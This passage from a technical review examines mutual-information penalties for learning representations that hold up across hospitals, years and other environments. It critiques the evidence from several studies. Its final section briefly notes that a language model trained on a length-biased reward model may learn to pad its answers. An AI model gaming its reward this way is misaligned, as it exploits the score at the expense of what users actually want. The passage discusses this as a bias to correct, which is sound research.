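Here d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, between the two hospitals' distributions. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the representations do. With exact alignment and base-2 logarithms, the formula gives a lower bound of about 0.07 for these two hospitals. The direct count gives a much tighter bound of 0.4, but both are above zero, so exact alignment makes some error unavoidable.

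The theorem shows that better alignment raises the lower bound on the joint error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) summarises this as better alignment meaning a worse joint error, which is not strictly true, because a poor classifier may already be far above the bound. But the theorem does rule out a perfect classifier with a perfectly aligned representation. A correct diagnosis carries information about the hospital, since a patient with effusion is more likely to be from A. If each hospital supplies half the patients, guessing A for those with effusion and B for the rest is right 70 per cent of the time. An adversary that reduces this accuracy to 50 per cent has therefore made the diagnosis less accurate.

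Conditioning on the diagnosis removes the conflict, as it does for sex. Among patients with effusion, a z1 that contains exactly the diagnosis is the same at both hospitals. But computing the penalty then requires diagnoses from both hospitals, and a developer has none from a hospital that will only use the finished network.

Alignment can fail even when labels are equally frequent in every environment. The 2019 paper gives an example with a single measurement x. In the first environment, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and cases above −½ are positive. In the second, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and cases below 1½ are positive. Half the cases in each environment are positive, and the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every case correctly.

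If the encoder adds 1 to x in the first environment and subtracts 1 in the second, both sets of values fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so z contains no information about the environment. But values above ½ belong to the positive class in the first environment and the negative class in the second. At each value of z, every classifier is wrong in exactly one of the two environments. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, and a classifier that is always right in the first environment is always wrong in the second.

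The older bound behind Ganin and colleagues' adversarial method remains valid here, but it is useless because of one term, the lowest total error that a single classifier can reach across both environments. That term rises from 0 to 1 when the encoder moves the data. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* replaces it with the distance between the two environments' labelling rules. This makes explicit that the environments need the same rule for turning z into a label, as well as the same distribution of z.

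### Ordinary training as the benchmark

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) set the standard for tests on held-out environments. It introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets that each cover several environments, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing a model's settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results across all the datasets. The nine algorithms predate most of the MI penalties, so the result doesn't establish how well those penalties work, but it does show that a gain over poorly tuned ordinary training is weak evidence for a method.

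Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. That objection applies to λ, the weight of the penalty. A λ of zero does best on validation images from the training hospitals, as the planted X-ray experiment showed, and a developer has no images from the hospital where the network will be used. Leaving out one training hospital at a time and choosing the λ that does best on the missing one is a reasonable rule, but it tunes λ only to the differences among those hospitals.

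These disappointing results may occur because the penalties raise the training error. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that adding a penalty to the loss can make a model worse in both old and new environments. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that fit the training data as well as possible.

For the split X-ray representation, the encoder that stores exactly the diagnosis in z1 and exactly the sex in z2 has the lowest MI of all encoders that fit both labels perfectly. Minimising the MI under the constraint would therefore keep a copy of sex out of z1, with no need to choose λ. The argument requires the image to determine both labels. If the fluid is often too faint to see, the best fit to the training data uses the patient's sex to predict the diagnosis, and the constraint would keep that information in z1.

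### Held-out years, languages and universities

In *CGRL*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a comparison on naturally occurring shifts. Their networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations or users linked by follows. For the citation graph, they trained on papers from before 2014 and tested on later ones. For Twitch, a streaming platform, they trained on the German, Portuguese and Russian user networks and tested on three others. A third test used web pages from different universities.

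The comparison includes DANN, an adversarial method from Ganin and colleagues that trains an encoder to produce representations from which the environment is hard to predict. Of the methods tested, DANN is the closest to penalising the MI between the representation and the environment. The Twitch figures are AUROCs and the others are accuracies in per cent. All are for the same basic type of graph network.

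| Held-out environment | Ordinary training | DANN | CGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2014–2015 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 61.4 |
| Papers from 2016–2017 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 60.1 |
| Papers from 2018–2020 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| Twitch, Spanish | 66.1 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Twitch, French | 52.6 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Twitch, English | 63.2 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Other universities | 16.1 | 15.1 | 23.0 |

Hiding the environment with DANN made almost no difference. DANN was within 0.3 points of ordinary training on the papers and on Twitch, and one point worse on the universities. With a second type of network, it was ahead on all seven tests, by less than one point each. These results fit the older DomainBed result. Lu and colleagues' comparison is only indirect evidence about critic-based penalties, because it includes no probe measuring how much information about the environment the adversary removed.

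CGRL itself did much better, but it has no MI penalty, so its success is not evidence for one. Lu and colleagues describe its representation as having a within-class and a between-class component. Its losses pull nodes of the same class together, push different classes apart and reconstruct the graph. They use MI only to monitor training, and they measure it between the representation and the correct labels, where it should be high. Most of the gain on the latest papers comes from the reconstruction term, without which accuracy falls from 59.5 to 46.8 per cent, close to that of ordinary training.

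### Healthcare records

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal Representation Learning in Healthcare*, use a MINE-type penalty. Their network predicts outcomes such as death in hospital from several kinds of patient data. It has one stream meant for causal features and another for biased features, and the penalty discourages dependence between them. To train the second stream without bias labels, they give more weight in its loss to examples that the network already classifies confidently, assuming that these are the ones with an easy shortcut.

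In an ablation, the researchers retrained the models without the penalty to isolate its effect. The AUROC for predicting death in MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a Boston hospital, fell from 91.1 to 89.5 with one base model and from 92.2 to 90.5 with the other. Across both base models and five prediction tasks, the penalty added between 0.7 and 2.2 points.

These gains are hard to attribute to the removal of spurious correlations. Zhu, Gong and colleagues report no separate results for hospitals that were absent from training. Removing a shortcut that still works in the test data should lower the score or leave it unchanged. The penalty may have helped in some other way, for example by reducing overfitting.

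The design also departs from the theory in two ways. The final classifier receives both streams, so it can use the biased features even if the streams are independent. And the critic's mismatched pairs always combine patients with different labels, whereas estimating MI requires pairing patients at random. If each stream contained only the same balanced yes-or-no label, the streams would agree in every true pair and in no mismatched pair. The quantity that the critic estimates would then be infinite, while the true MI would be 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore penalises label information shared by the two streams much more heavily than MI would.

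A better test is possible with the same data. One of the three datasets, eICU, covers 208 US hospitals, so a researcher could train models on most of them, with and without the penalty, and test on the rest.

### Sentiment in speech and video

Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning from a Causal Inference Perspective*, predict a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and face. They split the features of each into an invariant and a spurious part. Their theory requires minimising the mutual information between the two parts, but they use an orthogonality penalty instead, which can be zero even when the parts are dependent.

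Mai and Han create artificial training environments by adding different amounts of random noise to the same features. A second penalty keeps the invariant part the same at every noise level. This may protect against a poor microphone, but the added noise does not change how often smiling speakers say positive things. The theorem for the method also assumes that the label is independent of the environment, which excludes the differences in label frequency that cause the problem in the two-hospital example. They acknowledge that added noise may not capture the complexity of real shifts.

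The main test under shift used a version of a standard sentiment dataset in which an algorithm had rearranged the test data to change the correlations between words and sentiment. The method correctly classified 84.4 per cent of the clips as positive or negative, compared with 82.1 per cent for the best competitor. This test is harder than an ordinary train-test split, but the experimenter still decides which correlation changes.

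In the ablation, which used the ordinary test set, removing the orthogonality penalty lowered two-way accuracy from 89.6 to 86.9 per cent. On a finer seven-way scale, accuracy fell from 49.8 to 45.7 per cent, slightly below the 46.3 of a plain network with none of the added components. The penalty may therefore be useful mainly because it offsets a side effect of the other components. On the shifted test set, Mai and Han varied the penalty's weight and found that accuracy fell when it was very small or very large. This suggests that the penalty matters there too, but varying the weight around a tuned setting is weaker evidence than retraining without the penalty and retuning the rest.

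Neither of these studies compares a network with and without its penalty in an environment held out from training. Lu and colleagues do test in such an environment, but they don't use a penalty of this kind.

### Reward models for language models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. People often prefer the longer answer, so length can become a spurious cue, and a language model trained on the scores may learn to pad its answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* uses an MI penalty against such biases. The choice between conditional and unconditional independence matters here too, because a fuller answer is often both longer and better. Suppose that people prefer the longer answer in 65 per cent of pairs. By Zhao and Gordon's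 bound, a reward model whose choices are independent of which answer is longer can then agree with people in at most 85 per cent of pairs. The ceiling for the X-rays was lower, at 55 per cent, because the correlation was much stronger. A test on pairs of equal length would correspond to the balanced X-ray set, but the reward model could pass it by relying on other spurious cues, such as bullet points or a confident tone. A more demanding test would be to train the same reward model with and without the penalty, tune both equally well, and compare them on the preferences of users who supplied none of the training data.
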